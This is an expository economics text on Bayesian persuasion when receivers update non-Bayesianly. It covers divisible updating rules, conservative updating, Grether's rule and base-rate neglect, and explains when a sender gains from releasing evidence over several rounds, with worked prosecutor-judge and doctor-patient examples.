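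Many plausible rules are not divisible. Suppose a receiver distorts the probability of each signal and then applies Bayes' rule to the distorted probabilities. Cripps shows that the only divisible rules of this type are those that raise the probabilities to a fixed power, which is Grether's rule with $\alpha=1$. A receiver who exaggerates small probabilities by any other formula will reach beliefs that depend on how the evidence arrived.

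Some absurd rules are still divisible. A receiver who mixes up the two states, becoming more convinced of guilt whenever the evidence points to innocence, reaches the same belief however the evidence is grouped. So does a receiver who never changes her mind, although Cripps's other conditions exclude her.

A divisible receiver's beliefs need not average to her prior. If the judge with $\beta=0.5$ sees one result from the 75% test, her belief rises from 0.3 to 0.426 with probability 0.4 and falls to 0.198 with probability 0.6, for an average of 0.289. A conservative judge's beliefs do average to her prior after any one experiment, but her updating rule is not divisible, so timing can still matter. The 2018 version of *Divisible Updating* shows that a divisible rule that always keeps the average belief equal to the prior must be Bayes' rule, given the other conditions.

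### From the test to the sender's payoff

If a receiver fails the test, some sequences of signals leave her with beliefs that one experiment would not have produced from the same evidence. The sender may still not profit from this, because a different single experiment might produce the same distribution of beliefs. Three results show when no single experiment can do so.

In the 2026 version of the paper, Kobayashi compares one round of persuasion with two, for rules that meet three regularity conditions:

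- The receiver never rules out a state that the correct posterior leaves possible.
- Her belief varies continuously with her prior and the correct posterior.
- From a given prior, different correct posteriors lead her to different beliefs.

Theorem 1 also assumes prior independence under certainty, meaning that a receiver who sees proof of a particular state ends up with the same belief whatever she believed before. Under these conditions, the rule is divisible if and only if the sender's best payoff is the same with one round as with two in every environment.

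An environment here is any combination of a finite set of states, a prior that gives each state positive probability, a compact set of actions, and continuous payoff functions for the sender and receiver. The sender's payoff may depend on the state as well as the action. The other premises of the redundancy theorem still hold, so the sender can run any experiment and the receiver acts once, at the end.

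Half of Theorem 1 is straightforward. If the rule is divisible, the receiver's final belief depends only on her prior and the final correct posterior. One experiment can produce any distribution of correct posteriors that two can, so it can also produce the same pairs of sender and receiver beliefs. Kobayashi notes that this half extends to any number of rounds.

To prove the other half, Kobayashi must show that some sender gains whenever the rule is not divisible. The proof uses a receiver whose action is to report her belief, with a penalty that makes honest reporting best for her. The sender's payoff can then be any continuous function of that belief. So, as with limited experiments, some sender gains whenever two rounds produce a distribution of the receiver's beliefs that one round can't.

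Theorem 1 doesn't cover conservative updating, which violates prior independence under certainty. With $w=0.5$, a judge who sees proof of guilt moves to 0.65 if her prior was 0.3, but to 0.75 if it was 0.5. Kobayashi's Theorem 2 instead assumes that an uninformative experiment leaves the receiver's belief unchanged, which conservative updating satisfies. Theorem 2 covers only senders who care about the action and not the state, and it replaces divisibility with a looser condition, weak divisibility.

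If the correct posterior is $q$ after the first round and $r$ after the second, divisibility requires the receiver's final belief to be $D_p(r)$. Weak divisibility requires only that it be $D_p(Mr)$, where $M$ is an invertible linear map that takes beliefs to beliefs and may depend on $p$ and $q$. So a second round may have the effect of shifting the final correct posterior, provided that, for given $p$ and $q$, the same $M$ applies to every $r$.

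This is enough because linear maps preserve averages. The shifted posteriors still average to the prior, so the sender can design a single experiment that produces them directly and leaves the receiver with the same beliefs. The sender's own beliefs will differ, since he now ends at $Mr$ instead of $r$. This would matter if his payoff depended on the state, so the theorem excludes such senders. In Theorem 1, the difference disappears because prior independence under certainty forces $M$ to leave every certain belief unchanged, and a linear map that does this is the identity.

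Conservative updating is not even weakly divisible. With $w=0.5$ and a prior of 0.5, a first result of "no" lowers the correct posterior to 0.25 and the receiver's belief to 0.375. After a second experiment, her belief is 0.1875 if the result proves innocence, 0.6875 if it proves guilt, and 0.509 if it brings the correct posterior back to 0.5. In one round, a conservative receiver's belief is a straight-line function of the correct posterior, and a linear shift would keep it straight. Her belief when the correct posterior is 0.5 would then have to be 0.4375, halfway between her beliefs in the other two cases.

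Kobayashi gives a version of this argument for every strength of the bias. An extra round can't hurt the sender here, because he can always make it uninformative. So for every $w$ strictly between 0 and 1, some sender strictly gains from a second round. This conclusion doesn't always follow from Theorem 1, because a compulsory second round can hurt the sender under some of the rules the theorem covers.

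Yang and Yang reach full divisibility by another route. Their Corollary 6 covers rules that are continuous, lead from different correct posteriors to different beliefs, and leave the belief unchanged when there is no news. For these rules, extra rounds never help any sender, from any pair of priors, if and only if the rule is divisible. They derive this from their result on composition-closed sets of belief changes. They get the stronger condition by allowing more kinds of sender. The sender's payoff can be almost any function of the two players' final beliefs, so he may, for example, have to pay for information or need it for his own decision.

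| | Further assumption about the rule | What the sender's payoff may depend on | Timing never matters exactly when the rule is | Conservative updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobayashi, Theorem 1 | Proof of a state leads to the same belief from any prior | Action and state | Divisible | Not covered |
| Kobayashi, Theorem 2 | No news, no change in belief | Action only | Weakly divisible | Fails |
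| Yang and Yang, Corollary 6 | No news, no change in belief | Both players' final beliefs | Divisible | Fails |

Kobayashi also observes that with senders as general as Yang and Yang's, the regularity conditions alone ensure that divisibility determines whether staging can help. The theorems therefore differ mostly because they consider different senders, and the differences rarely matter to someone checking a particular updating rule. Grether's rule with $\alpha=1$ is divisible, so staging does not help an ordinary sender. Conservative updating fails the test under both results that cover it.

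### A failed test may not matter to this sender

All three theorems are about what happens across every environment, so if a rule fails the test, timing matters in some problem, but perhaps not in the one at hand. For example, a conservative judge with a prior of 0.6 convicts everyone without any evidence, so the prosecutor has nothing to gain from one experiment or ten. Kobayashi gives a less trivial example, in which the judge gives her prior too much weight ($\alpha$ above 1). The judge's rule isn't divisible, yet the prosecutor does equally well with one round and with two.

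The proofs don't help much in finding the problems where timing matters, because they show only that a suitable payoff function exists, and it may be one that no real sender has. Azrieli and Das criticize both papers for this and work instead with standard examples such as the prosecutor and the judge. The test also doesn't measure how much a sender could gain. The gap between 0.491 and 0.509 matters a great deal to a prosecutor whose judge convicts at 0.5, but hardly at all to a sender whose payoff changes slowly with the receiver's belief.

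### A divisible receiver can still be misled

If a rule passes, the sender can ignore timing. But the receiver may still make bad decisions, and more information may make them worse.

Whitmeyer (2023), in *Bayes = Blackwell, Almost*, looks for the updating rules under which a more informative experiment never lowers the receiver's expected payoff, whatever decision she faces. The receiver acts on her distorted belief, but Whitmeyer calculates her expected payoff using the correct one. Among systematic distortions that vary smoothly with the correct posterior, only Bayes' rule and rules that lead to the same belief whatever the evidence have this property. With at least three states, the same holds for distortions that are only continuous. With two states, there are a few continuous exceptions, such as one that matches Bayes' rule within some range of beliefs but never goes beyond the ends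 of that range.

Grether's rule with $\alpha=1$ is smooth, so unless $\beta$ is 1, extra information hurts the receiver in some decisions. Suppose our judge over-reacts, with $\beta=2$. Without an investigation, she acquits everyone and decides 70 of 100 cases correctly. The prosecutor then runs an experiment that gives signal g for all 30 guilty defendants and 45 of the 70 innocent ones. Signal g is 1.56 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. The judge squares this ratio to 2.42, which raises her odds of guilt from 3:7 to slightly better than even. She convicts all 75 defendants with signal g, although only 40% of them are guilty, and decides only 55 cases correctly.

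Under-reaction can make information harmful too. With $\beta=0.5$, the prosecutor's best experiment leads the judge to convict about 43 defendants in 100, each of whom is guilty with probability 0.7, and she decides 87% of all cases correctly. Suppose she also sees a further test on these defendants, which proves a quarter of them guilty and lowers the Bayesian probability of guilt for the rest to 0.6. She should still convict them all. But because she under-reacts, she convicts only when that probability is at least 0.7, so she acquits the rest and her accuracy drops to 81%.

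The prosecutor's best conviction rate also depends on the size of the bias. It is about 43% if $\beta$ is 0.5, 60% if the judge is Bayesian, and 76% if $\beta$ is 2. He can reach each rate with one experiment, and no sequence of experiments can exceed it.

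## Repeating information to a receiver who under-reacts

With one experiment, the prosecutor does equally well whether the judge follows Grether's rule (α = 1, β = 0.5) or updates conservatively (w = 0.5). Extra rounds don't help him with the Grether judge, whose rule is divisible, but they do with the conservative one. Azrieli and Das show that senders gain from extra rounds with conservative receivers in many standard persuasion problems.

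The gain comes from an anchor that moves. The anchor is the belief towards which a biased receiver's new belief is pulled. In Azrieli and Das's main model, it is whatever she believed after the previous message, and her original prior has no further influence. (With some other anchors, several of the results below fail.)

### A second attempt at a conviction

Suppose the prior probability of guilt is 0.25. The conservative judge still needs a belief of 0.5 to convict, and since she moves only halfway to the correct posterior, that posterior must be at least 0.75. The signal must therefore raise the odds of guilt from 1:3 to at least 3:1, so it must be at least nine times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. The prosecutor's best single experiment gives signal g for every guilty defendant and one innocent defendant in nine. Of 588 defendants (a number that avoids fractions),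 147 are guilty. All of them and 49 of the 441 innocent ones get signal g, and the judge convicts these 196.

The other 392 defendants are all innocent. The prosecutor knows this because a guilty defendant never produces signal i. A Bayesian judge would know it too, and no further evidence could change her belief. But the conservative judge lowers her probability of guilt only halfway to 0, from 0.25 to 0.125.

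At that belief, she convicts if a new signal would take a Bayesian to 0.875, since 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.5. The Bayesian's odds would have to move from 1:7 to 7:1, which takes a likelihood ratio of 49. So the prosecutor runs a second experiment that would give g for any guilty defendant and gives it for one innocent defendant in 49. She convicts the 8 of the 392 who get g, which brings the total to 204 out of 588, or about 34.7%, compared with 33.3% from the best single experiment.

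He can keep going, but each failure halves the judge's belief and makes the evidence she needs more than four times as strong:

| Attempt | Judge's belief beforehand | Likelihood ratio needed | Convictions added (per 588 defendants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 9 | 196 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 49 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 225 | 1.7 |

This is not the best two-round plan, but it already does better than any single experiment.

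An example in the 2025 version of Kobayashi's paper seems to show the opposite, but its result holds only if the judge's anchor stays at her original prior. The example uses the same judge with a prior of 0.3, at which the best single experiment convicts 42.9% of defendants. The prosecutor instead starts with a milder experiment, which moves the correct posterior to 0.5 with probability 3/7 and to 0.15 otherwise, and then runs the best second experiment he can. Kobayashi reports that this hurts him, because each round brings back the pull towards the prior. With the anchor fixed at the original prior, the plan does convict fewer defendants, 42.2%. But if the anchor moves, the second experiment convicts 72% of defendants after the better first result and 22% after the worse one, or 43.6% overall.

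### Where the gain comes from

Azrieli and Das describe three forces that can make extra rounds help the sender. One is that repetition can move the receiver to beliefs that no single message could produce. With w = 0.5, even proof of guilt moves the judge only from 0.25 to 0.625. If she needed a belief of 0.7 to convict, no single experiment could produce a conviction. A second proof takes her from 0.625 to 0.8125, so a prosecutor who proves guilt twice can get every guilty defendant convicted.

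Even when a single message can produce the belief the sender wants, he can try again after a failure. The entire gain in the 17/49 example comes from trying again.

The remaining force is disagreement between the sender and the receiver. Once she has under-reacted to a signal, his expectation of her next belief need not equal her current one. Suppose a conclusive test has shown that a defendant is guilty. The prosecutor is certain of guilt, while the judge gives it a probability of 0.625. He knows that another conclusive test will raise her belief to 0.8125, but she thinks it may clear the defendant and expects her belief to stay at 0.625 on average. If he repeats every proof of guilt once and never repeats a proof of innocence, her final belief averages 0.25 × 0.8125 + 0.75 × 0.125 = 0.297. A single experiment always leaves a conservative receiver's average belief at her prior, which here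 is 0.25.

Disagreement can also work against the sender, as it does when the prosecutor retries. When the judge's belief in guilt is 0.125, she expects the second experiment to give signal g with probability 1/7. The prosecutor knows the defendant is innocent, so he puts the probability at 1/49. By his calculation, the experiment lowers her belief from 0.125 to 0.071 on average. He runs it anyway because she would acquit without it, so lowering her belief doesn't hurt him.

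### What the bias must look like

The 2026 version of Azrieli and Das's paper covers a wider class of systematic distortions. The arguments use four properties:

- Interior bias: a receiver who has not ruled out any state never does so, however conclusive the evidence.
- Eventual learning: if the sender keeps proving the same state, her belief in it approaches 1.
- Weak Bayes plausibility: the possible results of an experiment cannot all push her belief in the same direction. Some set of weights makes her possible new beliefs average to her old one, though these weights need not be the true probabilities.
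- Balance: her errors cannot all go the same way. An experiment cannot leave her belief too high after every result, or too low after every result, compared with the correct posterior.

Conservative updating has all four properties if w is strictly between 0 and 1. The receiver always keeps at least a fraction w of the probability she gave each state, so she rules nothing out. After $n$ proofs of the same state, her doubt is $w^n$ times its initial level, so she learns eventually. After any one experiment, her beliefs and the correct posteriors both average to the prior, which ensures weak Bayes plausibility and balance.

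### Two actions

The clearest result is for problems like the prosecutor's, where the receiver has two actions and the sender always prefers the same one. The sender gains from sequential release if and only if the receiver would not choose that action at her prior but would choose it at some belief that gives every state positive probability.

If the receiver would choose the sender's preferred action at her prior belief, the sender has nothing to gain. If she would choose it only when certain, and her bias is interior, she never will. In all other cases, we can start from the best single experiment and improve on it. That experiment must sometimes fail to persuade her. If she chose the action after every signal, she would also choose it at any average of the resulting beliefs. By weak Bayes plausibility, her prior is such an average, so she would choose the action at her prior, which is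 the case we have already excluded.

After a failed attempt at persuasion, the receiver is still not certain of anything, so the sender can run a test that gives strong but fallible evidence for a state in which his preferred action is best for her. She will take the action if enough of these tests in a row favor that state. This may require many false results, but the probability is above zero and trying does not make the sender worse off.

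The argument shows that a gain exists however slight the bias, but the gain may be tiny. If the judge is almost Bayesian, with w = 0.01, and the prior remains 0.25, the best single experiment gets 49.75% of defendants convicted. After a failure she still puts the probability of guilt at 0.0025, and a second attempt succeeds about once in 407 times, which raises the total to 49.87%.

### A sender whose payoff is linear in belief

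Some senders have no threshold to reach. For example, a firm's sales may be proportional to the quality that customers expect. A single experiment then doesn't help the sender, whether the receiver is Bayesian or conservative, but two rounds can help when the receiver is conservative.

Azrieli and Das's proof uses the selective repetition described above. The sender reveals the state and repeats the message only if the news is good. With two states, a prior $p$ on the good one and a payoff equal to the receiver's belief in it, good news first takes her to $1-w(1-p)$ and then to $1-w^2(1-p)$. Since the state is good with probability $p$, the repetition raises the sender's expected payoff by

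$$p(1-p)\,w(1-w).$$

The sender's gain from repeating information is zero if the receiver is Bayesian (w = 0) or never changes her mind (w = 1), and it is largest at w = 0.5. With more states, the sender can pick any state that is better for him than average and repeat only news about that state.

The sender would therefore rather face this receiver than a Bayesian. With only one experiment, a sender who cares only about the action would never have this preference, because he could do anything with a Bayesian that he can do with a conservative receiver. Extra rounds can make the conservative receiver better for him because they create disagreement.

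For other biases, the best single experiment may raise the average belief. Balance then implies that at least one of its signals leaves the receiver's estimate no higher than the correct one, and the sender can continue after that signal. If her estimate is too low, repeated disclosure raises it to the correct level on average. If it is correct, he can disclose the state and repeat only the good news.

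### A sender who wants what the receiver wants

A sender can gain from repetition even when the sender and receiver want the same thing. De Clippel and Zhang mention a doctor who wants what is best for a patient but knows that the patient reacts too little to bad news. Azrieli and Das prove that when the sender and receiver have the same preferences, extra rounds help if and only if the best single experiment gives them less than they would get if the receiver always knew the state.

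The sender can approach the full-information payoff by repeatedly revealing the truth, since eventual learning brings the receiver's belief as close to certainty as he likes. He cannot exceed that payoff, because a sender who shares the receiver's preferences can do no better than having her take the best action in every state.

In a version of Azrieli and Das's three-action example, a patient has one of two illnesses, each with probability 0.5. She can take a drug that targets the first illness, a drug that targets the second, or a general drug. A targeted drug is worth 1 if it matches her illness and 0 if it doesn't, and the general drug is worth 2/3 either way. She takes a targeted drug only if she thinks the illness it targets has a probability of at least 2/3.

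If the doctor reveals the illness once, the patient's belief in it rises to $1-w/2$. If w is at most 2/3, this belief is at least 2/3, so she takes the right drug and the doctor cannot gain from a second conversation. If w is above 2/3, no single message can persuade her to take either targeted drug. With w = 0.8, for example, a conclusive test raises her belief only to 0.6, so she takes the general drug and gets a payoff of 2/3. A second conclusive test raises her belief to 0.68, so she takes the right drug and gets a payoff of 1.

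Unlike a prosecutor, this doctor gains from repetition only if the patient's bias is strong enough. A mildly conservative patient already gets the full benefit of information from one fully revealing test. With two states, we can tell whether repetition helps by checking if a single full disclosure already leads the receiver to the best action in both.

### Crawford–Sobel preferences

In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's classic 1982 model of strategic communication, the state is a number, such as the proper budget for a project. The receiver wants her action to equal the state, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount $b$. In the version that Azrieli and Das use, each player's loss is the square of the distance between the receiver's action and that player's ideal action.

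Suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, $b$ is 0.1 and $w$ is 0.5. The receiver's best action equals her belief that the state is 1. With a conservative receiver, the sender's best single experiment reveals the state. If the state is 1, she chooses 0.75 and he wants 1.1. If it is 0, she chooses 0.25 and he wants 0.1. His average loss is (0.35² + 0.15²)/2 = 0.0725. If he reveals the state again whenever it is 1, her action in that state rises to 0.875 and his average loss falls to about 0.037.

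The same policy works for any positive $b$. In the highest state, the receiver's estimate is below the true state and the sender wants an action above it, so repeating the news must help the sender. If $b$ is negative, the sender repeats the news of the lowest state instead.

For other biases, full disclosure may not be the best single experiment. The 2026 proof therefore starts with whichever experiment is best and shows that, if $b$ is positive, some signal leaves the receiver's estimate no higher than the correct one. After that signal, the sender keeps revealing the state until her action is close to it, which leaves him with a loss of about $b^2$. His loss would have been larger if he had stopped at the signal, because her estimate was too low or because neither of them yet knew the state.

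The sender can do even better by also choosing when to stop in the low state. A second disclosure in that state lowers the receiver's action from 0.25 to 0.125, close to the sender's ideal of 0.1, and he then stops. If he also keeps repeating the news in the high state, his average loss approaches 0.005. With a Bayesian receiver, it could not fall below 0.01.

### Why Grether's rule gives no gain

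Extra rounds gain nothing with the Grether judge, even though she under-reacts too. This is true even at a prior of 0.25, where the prosecutor's best single experiment is the same for both judges.

The difference appears after signal i, which has zero likelihood for a guilty defendant. Zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so the Grether judge becomes certain that all 392 remaining defendants are innocent. A second experiment therefore cannot get any of them convicted. She under-reacts to all evidence except conclusive evidence, so her bias is not interior and the two-action result does not apply to her.

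The prosecutor could avoid this certainty by making the first experiment less conclusive, but because her rule is divisible, he still could not get more than a third of defendants convicted.

No rule with an interior bias and eventual learning can be divisible. If the receiver processes two proofs of guilt together, they amount to one. Under a divisible rule, the second proof and every later one would therefore leave her belief where the first put it. With an interior bias, that belief is short of certainty, so she would never learn. Yang and Yang exclude interior biases more directly, since their definition of a divisible rule requires that the right evidence can take the receiver to any belief, including certainty.

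### Would the judge see through it?

The eight extra convictions in the 17/49 example look absurd, because each of these defendants first produced signal i, which the judge knows a guilty person never produces. Whatever the second experiment shows, the two results together prove innocence. A judge who still had the first report would know that the later g was a false alarm.

Azrieli and Das assume that the receiver carries only her current belief from one message to the next and treats it as a full summary of what she has learned. When her belief is 0.125, she no longer takes into account that the earlier evidence was conclusive, so a signal with a likelihood ratio of 49 looks like a good reason to change her mind. If she instead reviewed all the evidence each time, worked out the correct posterior and under-reacted once to the total, the prosecutor would gain nothing from releasing the evidence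 in stages.

A Bayesian can safely rely on her latest belief because it contains all the relevant past information. A conservative judge's latest belief has lost some of the evidence, which she can recover only by going back to the file. Azrieli and Das defend the assumption that she updates from her latest belief alone as the best way to capture both biased updating and the arrival of information over time.

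The gain remains when the contradiction is less blatant. Suppose the prosecutor weakens the first experiment so that signal i leaves a 1% chance of guilt. With two rounds, the judge still convicts 34.6% of defendants. When she convicts in the second round, the correct probability of guilt is about 31%, so she is making a mistake, but she can no longer spot it from one impossible result.

The objection is also weaker if we distinguish a new test from a copy of an old one. In the model, the second experiment is a new test, and its result depends on whether the defendant is guilty. If the laboratory instead sent the same report on an imperfect test again, a conservative judge who knew this would have no reason to change her belief. A judge with correlation neglect would change hers, because she treats copies as independent evidence. De Clippel and Zhang show that $K$ copies of a signal affect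 such a judge as if she followed Grether's rule with α = 1 and β = $K$. Two copies of a positive result from the 75% test would multiply her odds of guilt by 9 instead of 3.

With conclusive tests, however, a new test is hardly different from a copy of the first result. An infallible test must give the same result every time, so running it again tells a careful receiver no more than rereading the first report. Plans that rely on repeated proof, such as the doctor's, are therefore the most vulnerable to a receiver who asks what the second message adds.

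*The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) tests experimentally whether people follow "prior sufficiency", its name for the principle that the latest belief should stand in for all past information. There is also evidence that people often fail to discount overlapping messages. Xie and Hayes (2022) asked participants which of two urns was more likely to be the source of evidence reported by several informants. Some informants relied only on their own observations, while others had also taken earlier testimony into account. In the first two of three experiments, participants generally updated the same way whether or not the testimony was independent. This makes it more plausible that a receiver would miss the overlap between messages, although these participants heard from several informants, not from one sender repeating himself.

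## Find what the receiver carries from one message to the next

The conservative judge can convict on a second attempt because she keeps only a lower belief from the first. Her bias alone doesn't imply that she keeps nothing else. The formula for conservative updating describes her reaction to one message, and we can extend it to two in several ways. These extensions all give the same belief after a single experiment, so we can't use data on one-message updating to determine which is right. But whether the prosecutor gains from releasing evidence in stages depends on the extension.

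### Three ways to apply one bias

Azrieli and Das describe three procedures. Here $\mu_0$ is the original prior, $\mu_n$ is the receiver's belief after $n$ signals, and $B(\mu,s)$ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives someone who starts at $\mu$ and sees signal $s$.

- Moving anchor: $\mu_n=w\,\mu_{n-1}+(1-w)\,B(\mu_{n-1},s_n)$. This is their main model, in which the latest belief is both the starting point for Bayes' rule and the anchor.
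- Fixed anchor: $\mu_n=w\,\mu_0+(1-w)\,B(\mu_{n-1},s_n)$. The receiver applies Bayes' rule to her latest belief, but the bias then pulls her back towards her original prior.
- One-time bias: $\mu_n=w\,\mu_0+(1-w)\,B(\mu_0,s_1,\dots,s_n)$. She processes all the signals correctly and under-reacts once, to the total.

Take a receiver with $w=0.5$ and a prior of 0.5, and show her results from the test that is right 75% of the time:

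| Results, in order | Moving anchor | Fixed anchor | One-time bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| yes, yes | 0.729 | 0.667 | 0.7 |
| yes, no | 0.491 | 0.429 | 0.5 |
| no, yes | 0.509 | 0.571 | 0.5 |
| five in a row "yes" | 0.910 | 0.683 | 0.748 |
| "yes" without end | approaches 1 | approaches 0.683 | approaches 0.75 |

Enough evidence eventually convinces her if the anchor moves, but with a fixed anchor her belief levels off at 0.683, where the pull back to 0.5 cancels the effect of another "yes". The fixed anchor also makes the order of the signals matter much more, because the pull towards 0.5 in the second round undoes part of what she learned in the first.

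### Why a one-time bias restores the theorem

If the receiver applies her bias only once, her final belief depends only on her original prior and the final correct posterior. A single experiment can produce any distribution of correct posteriors that a tree can, so it can also produce the same distorted beliefs. This argument applies to every systematic distortion, divisible or not.

In the example with 588 defendants and a prior of 0.25, signal i proves that 392 of them are innocent. A judge with a one-time bias still gives each of the 392 a 0.125 probability of guilt. No later result can raise the correct posterior from zero, so her belief stays at 0.125 and the prosecutor gets only his original 196 convictions.

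Besides her latest belief, this judge has to remember her original prior and either the evidence or the correct posterior. That is plausible if she rereads the whole file before ruling. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, mention another way to get the same result. Someone might collect information passively and update only when she has a decision to make. The receiver in a persuasion problem decides once, at the end, so she would treat all the messages as one signal, and the sender would gain nothing by staging them.

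In their own model, the receiver carries her latest belief forward. They find it hard to say what the "original" prior would be, since a person's belief when we first observe her already results from earlier updating. The judge's 0.25 at the start of the trial may reflect the charge sheet and the morning paper. This is a problem for the fixed anchor too, because both procedures require us to say when updating began.

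Under the moving anchor, only the level of a belief matters, not how the person reached it. In an example from Sarnoff, a manager has the same opinion of two people, a new hire she judges by a reference and an employee whose work she has watched for a year. If both now do equally well on a task, the moving anchor implies that she will revise her opinion of each by the same amount. In Sarnoff's experiment, people didn't generally behave this way.

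### What a fixed anchor does to the sender

With a fixed anchor, repeating a proof does not raise the receiver's belief any further. With $w=0.5$ and a prior of 0.25, one proof of guilt moves the judge's belief to 0.625, and every later proof leaves it there. If she needed a belief of 0.7 to convict, no number of proofs would be enough. Similarly, when the doctor's patient has $w=0.8$, each conclusive test leaves her belief at 0.6, below the 2/3 she needs to take the right drug.

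Azrieli and Das note that conservative updating loses eventual learning under this procedure, which can make it harder for the sender to gain. They leave a fuller analysis for future work.

For the prosecutor, though, a fixed anchor is better than a moving one. After signal i, the judge's belief is 0.125 under either anchor. With the moving anchor, to convict, she then needs a result 49 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. With the fixed anchor, the bias pulls her back up towards 0.25, so a Bayesian posterior of 0.75 is enough, which requires a likelihood ratio of only 21 from odds of 1 to 7. The second attempt therefore convicts 392/21, or about 19, of the innocent defendants, compared with 8 under the moving anchor.

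The third attempt is no harder than the second because each failure returns the judge's belief to 0.125. Under the moving anchor, each failure would halve her belief again. The prosecutor can convict one in 21 of the remaining defendants on each attempt, so with enough attempts he convicts nearly everyone.

The prosecutor gains from a second round only if he can stop as soon as he succeeds. If every defendant has to go through both rounds, even an empty second message lowers the judge's belief from 0.5 to 0.375 and loses the conviction. His best plan is to leave the first message empty, which keeps her at her prior, and run his usual experiment second. This gives him a 33.3% conviction rate, the same as with one round.

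So a fixed anchor rules out gains that depend on extreme beliefs but makes failures easier to overcome. There is no general result yet on which senders gain overall. Azrieli and Das's proofs mostly rely on eventual learning, and concavification fails for the same reason as it does with a moving anchor.

### Base-rate neglect

Someone with base-rate neglect gives her prior too little weight when she updates. In Grether's rule, this means that $\alpha$ is below 1. Suppose that $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, so that she interprets the new signal correctly but takes the square root of her prior odds:

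$$\text{new odds}=\sqrt{\text{old odds}}\times L,$$

where $L$ is the signal's likelihood ratio.

Suppose the judge's prior probability of guilt is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. When she updates, she treats these as odds of 1 to 2, so she convicts on any result that is at least twice as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best single experiment gives signal g for all 20 who are guilty and 40 of the 80 who are innocent. She convicts all 60, whereas a Bayesian judge would convict at most 40 under any experiment.

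Suppose the judge carries her latest belief forward and the prosecutor begins with an empty message, one that is equally likely whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. A Bayesian would ignore the message, but this judge neglects her prior whenever she updates. She takes the square root of her odds of guilt, which moves them from 1:4 to 1:2. She takes the square root again when she sees the result of the real experiment, so a likelihood ratio of 1.41 is enough to convict. The prosecutor can therefore get signal g for about 57 of every 80 innocent defendants, which raises the conviction rate to 76.6%.

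| Empty messages before the experiment | Judge's belief before the experiment | Convictions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 60 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 76.6 |
| 2 | 0.414 | 87.3 |
| 3 | 0.457 | 93.4 |
| 9 | 0.499 | 99.9 |

Each empty message brings her closer to even odds, the point at which she convicts. With enough of them, the prosecutor can get almost everyone convicted using an experiment that reveals almost nothing. If she instead neglected her prior only once, after hearing everything, he could again get only 60% convicted.

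Kobayashi's Proposition 1 covers every value of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the prosecutor's problem, for priors below 0.5. Write $o$ for the prior odds of guilt. For $\alpha$ below 1, the best plan convicts all the guilty and the following share of the innocent:

$$\text{one round: } o^{\alpha/\beta}\qquad\qquad \text{two rounds: } o^{\alpha^2/\beta}.$$

Since $o$ and $\alpha$ are both below 1, the two-round share is always larger. The value of $\beta$ affects only the size of the gain. With $\beta=0.5$, for example, a second round raises the conviction rate from 40% to 60%. Kobayashi also shows that the best first message is empty, so the whole gain comes from making the judge update an extra time.

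If $\alpha$ is 1 or more, the prosecutor does equally well with one round or two. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the judge gives her prior too much weight, so an empty message at the start moves her away from conviction. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, it would lower her belief from 0.2 to 0.06. The prosecutor avoids this by running his experiment first. The experiment takes her belief to either 0.5 or 0, and an empty message afterward changes neither belief, because even odds raised to any power stay even and zero odds stay zero.

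### Empty messages and silence

In this model the judge neglects her prior only when she updates, so an adjournment would not help the prosecutor. He has to give her something she treats as evidence, such as a character witness who turns out to know nothing relevant.

Benjamin and colleagues trace the distinction to an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people for the probability that a man drawn from a group of engineers and lawyers was an engineer. People who heard nothing about him gave the proportion of engineers in the group, which was either 70% or 30%. Those who read a description that fitted both professions equally well gave a median answer of 50%, whichever the proportion was. Later studies sometimes failed to find this effect, but Benjamin and colleagues consider the evidence supportive on the whole.

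Because any update weakens the prior, weak evidence can move this judge in the wrong direction. Suppose she starts with a 0.2 belief in guilt and sees a result that is only 0.8 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. The result is evidence of innocence, but her odds become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and her belief in guilt rises to 0.29. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that a persuader who can choose whether to reveal a signal may withhold even good news if he is happy with what the audience already believes, and may reveal bad news if he is unhappy with it.

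### Is the prediction too extreme?

In the limit, the prosecutor convicts everyone. Kobayashi calls such outcomes unnatural in some contexts and suggests that avoiding them may require a cap on the number of rounds or a different updating rule.

Informative messages can cause the trouble too. Suppose the prosecutor has only the 75% test and repeats it until the first positive result. After each negative result, the judge takes the square root of her odds and divides it by three. Her odds start at 1 to 4 and fall towards 1 to 9, but never reach it, because older results lose weight as fast as new ones arrive. When a positive result comes, she takes the square root of her odds, which is always above 1/3, and triples it, which puts her odds above even. One positive result is therefore enough to convict, however many negatives came before it.

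With up to ten tests per defendant, the judge convicts 95.5 defendants in 100. If the only positive is the tenth result, the correct odds of guilt are about 1 to 26,000. A Bayesian judge with the same prior would convict at most 28.9 in 100, however many times the prosecutor retested. The evidence is all real, and the prosecutor gains only because the judge gives old results too little weight.

The prediction also depends on how the judge divides the possibilities. Empty messages push her towards giving every hypothesis equal weight. Suppose she splits guilt into "acted alone" and "had an accomplice", each with a prior of 0.1, and keeps innocence as one hypothesis at 0.8. Two empty messages then raise her total probability of guilt to 0.54, and she convicts everyone without any evidence. Benjamin and colleagues consider this kind of dependence awkward for anyone applying the model, but also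 a real feature of how people judge probabilities.

I would therefore trust the direction of the two-round result more than its size, and the many-round limit hardly at all.

### When another round can hurt

Extra rounds could hurt a sender only if he must send a fixed number of messages, because otherwise he can stop.

Even then, the sender loses nothing if an empty message leaves the receiver's belief unchanged, since he can fill the unwanted rounds with empty messages. Kobayashi calls this property invariance under no information. Conservative updating with a moving anchor and Grether's rule with $\alpha=1$ both have it. With a fixed anchor, an empty message leaves the receiver's belief unchanged only while she is still at her original prior, so the sender should put the empty rounds first.

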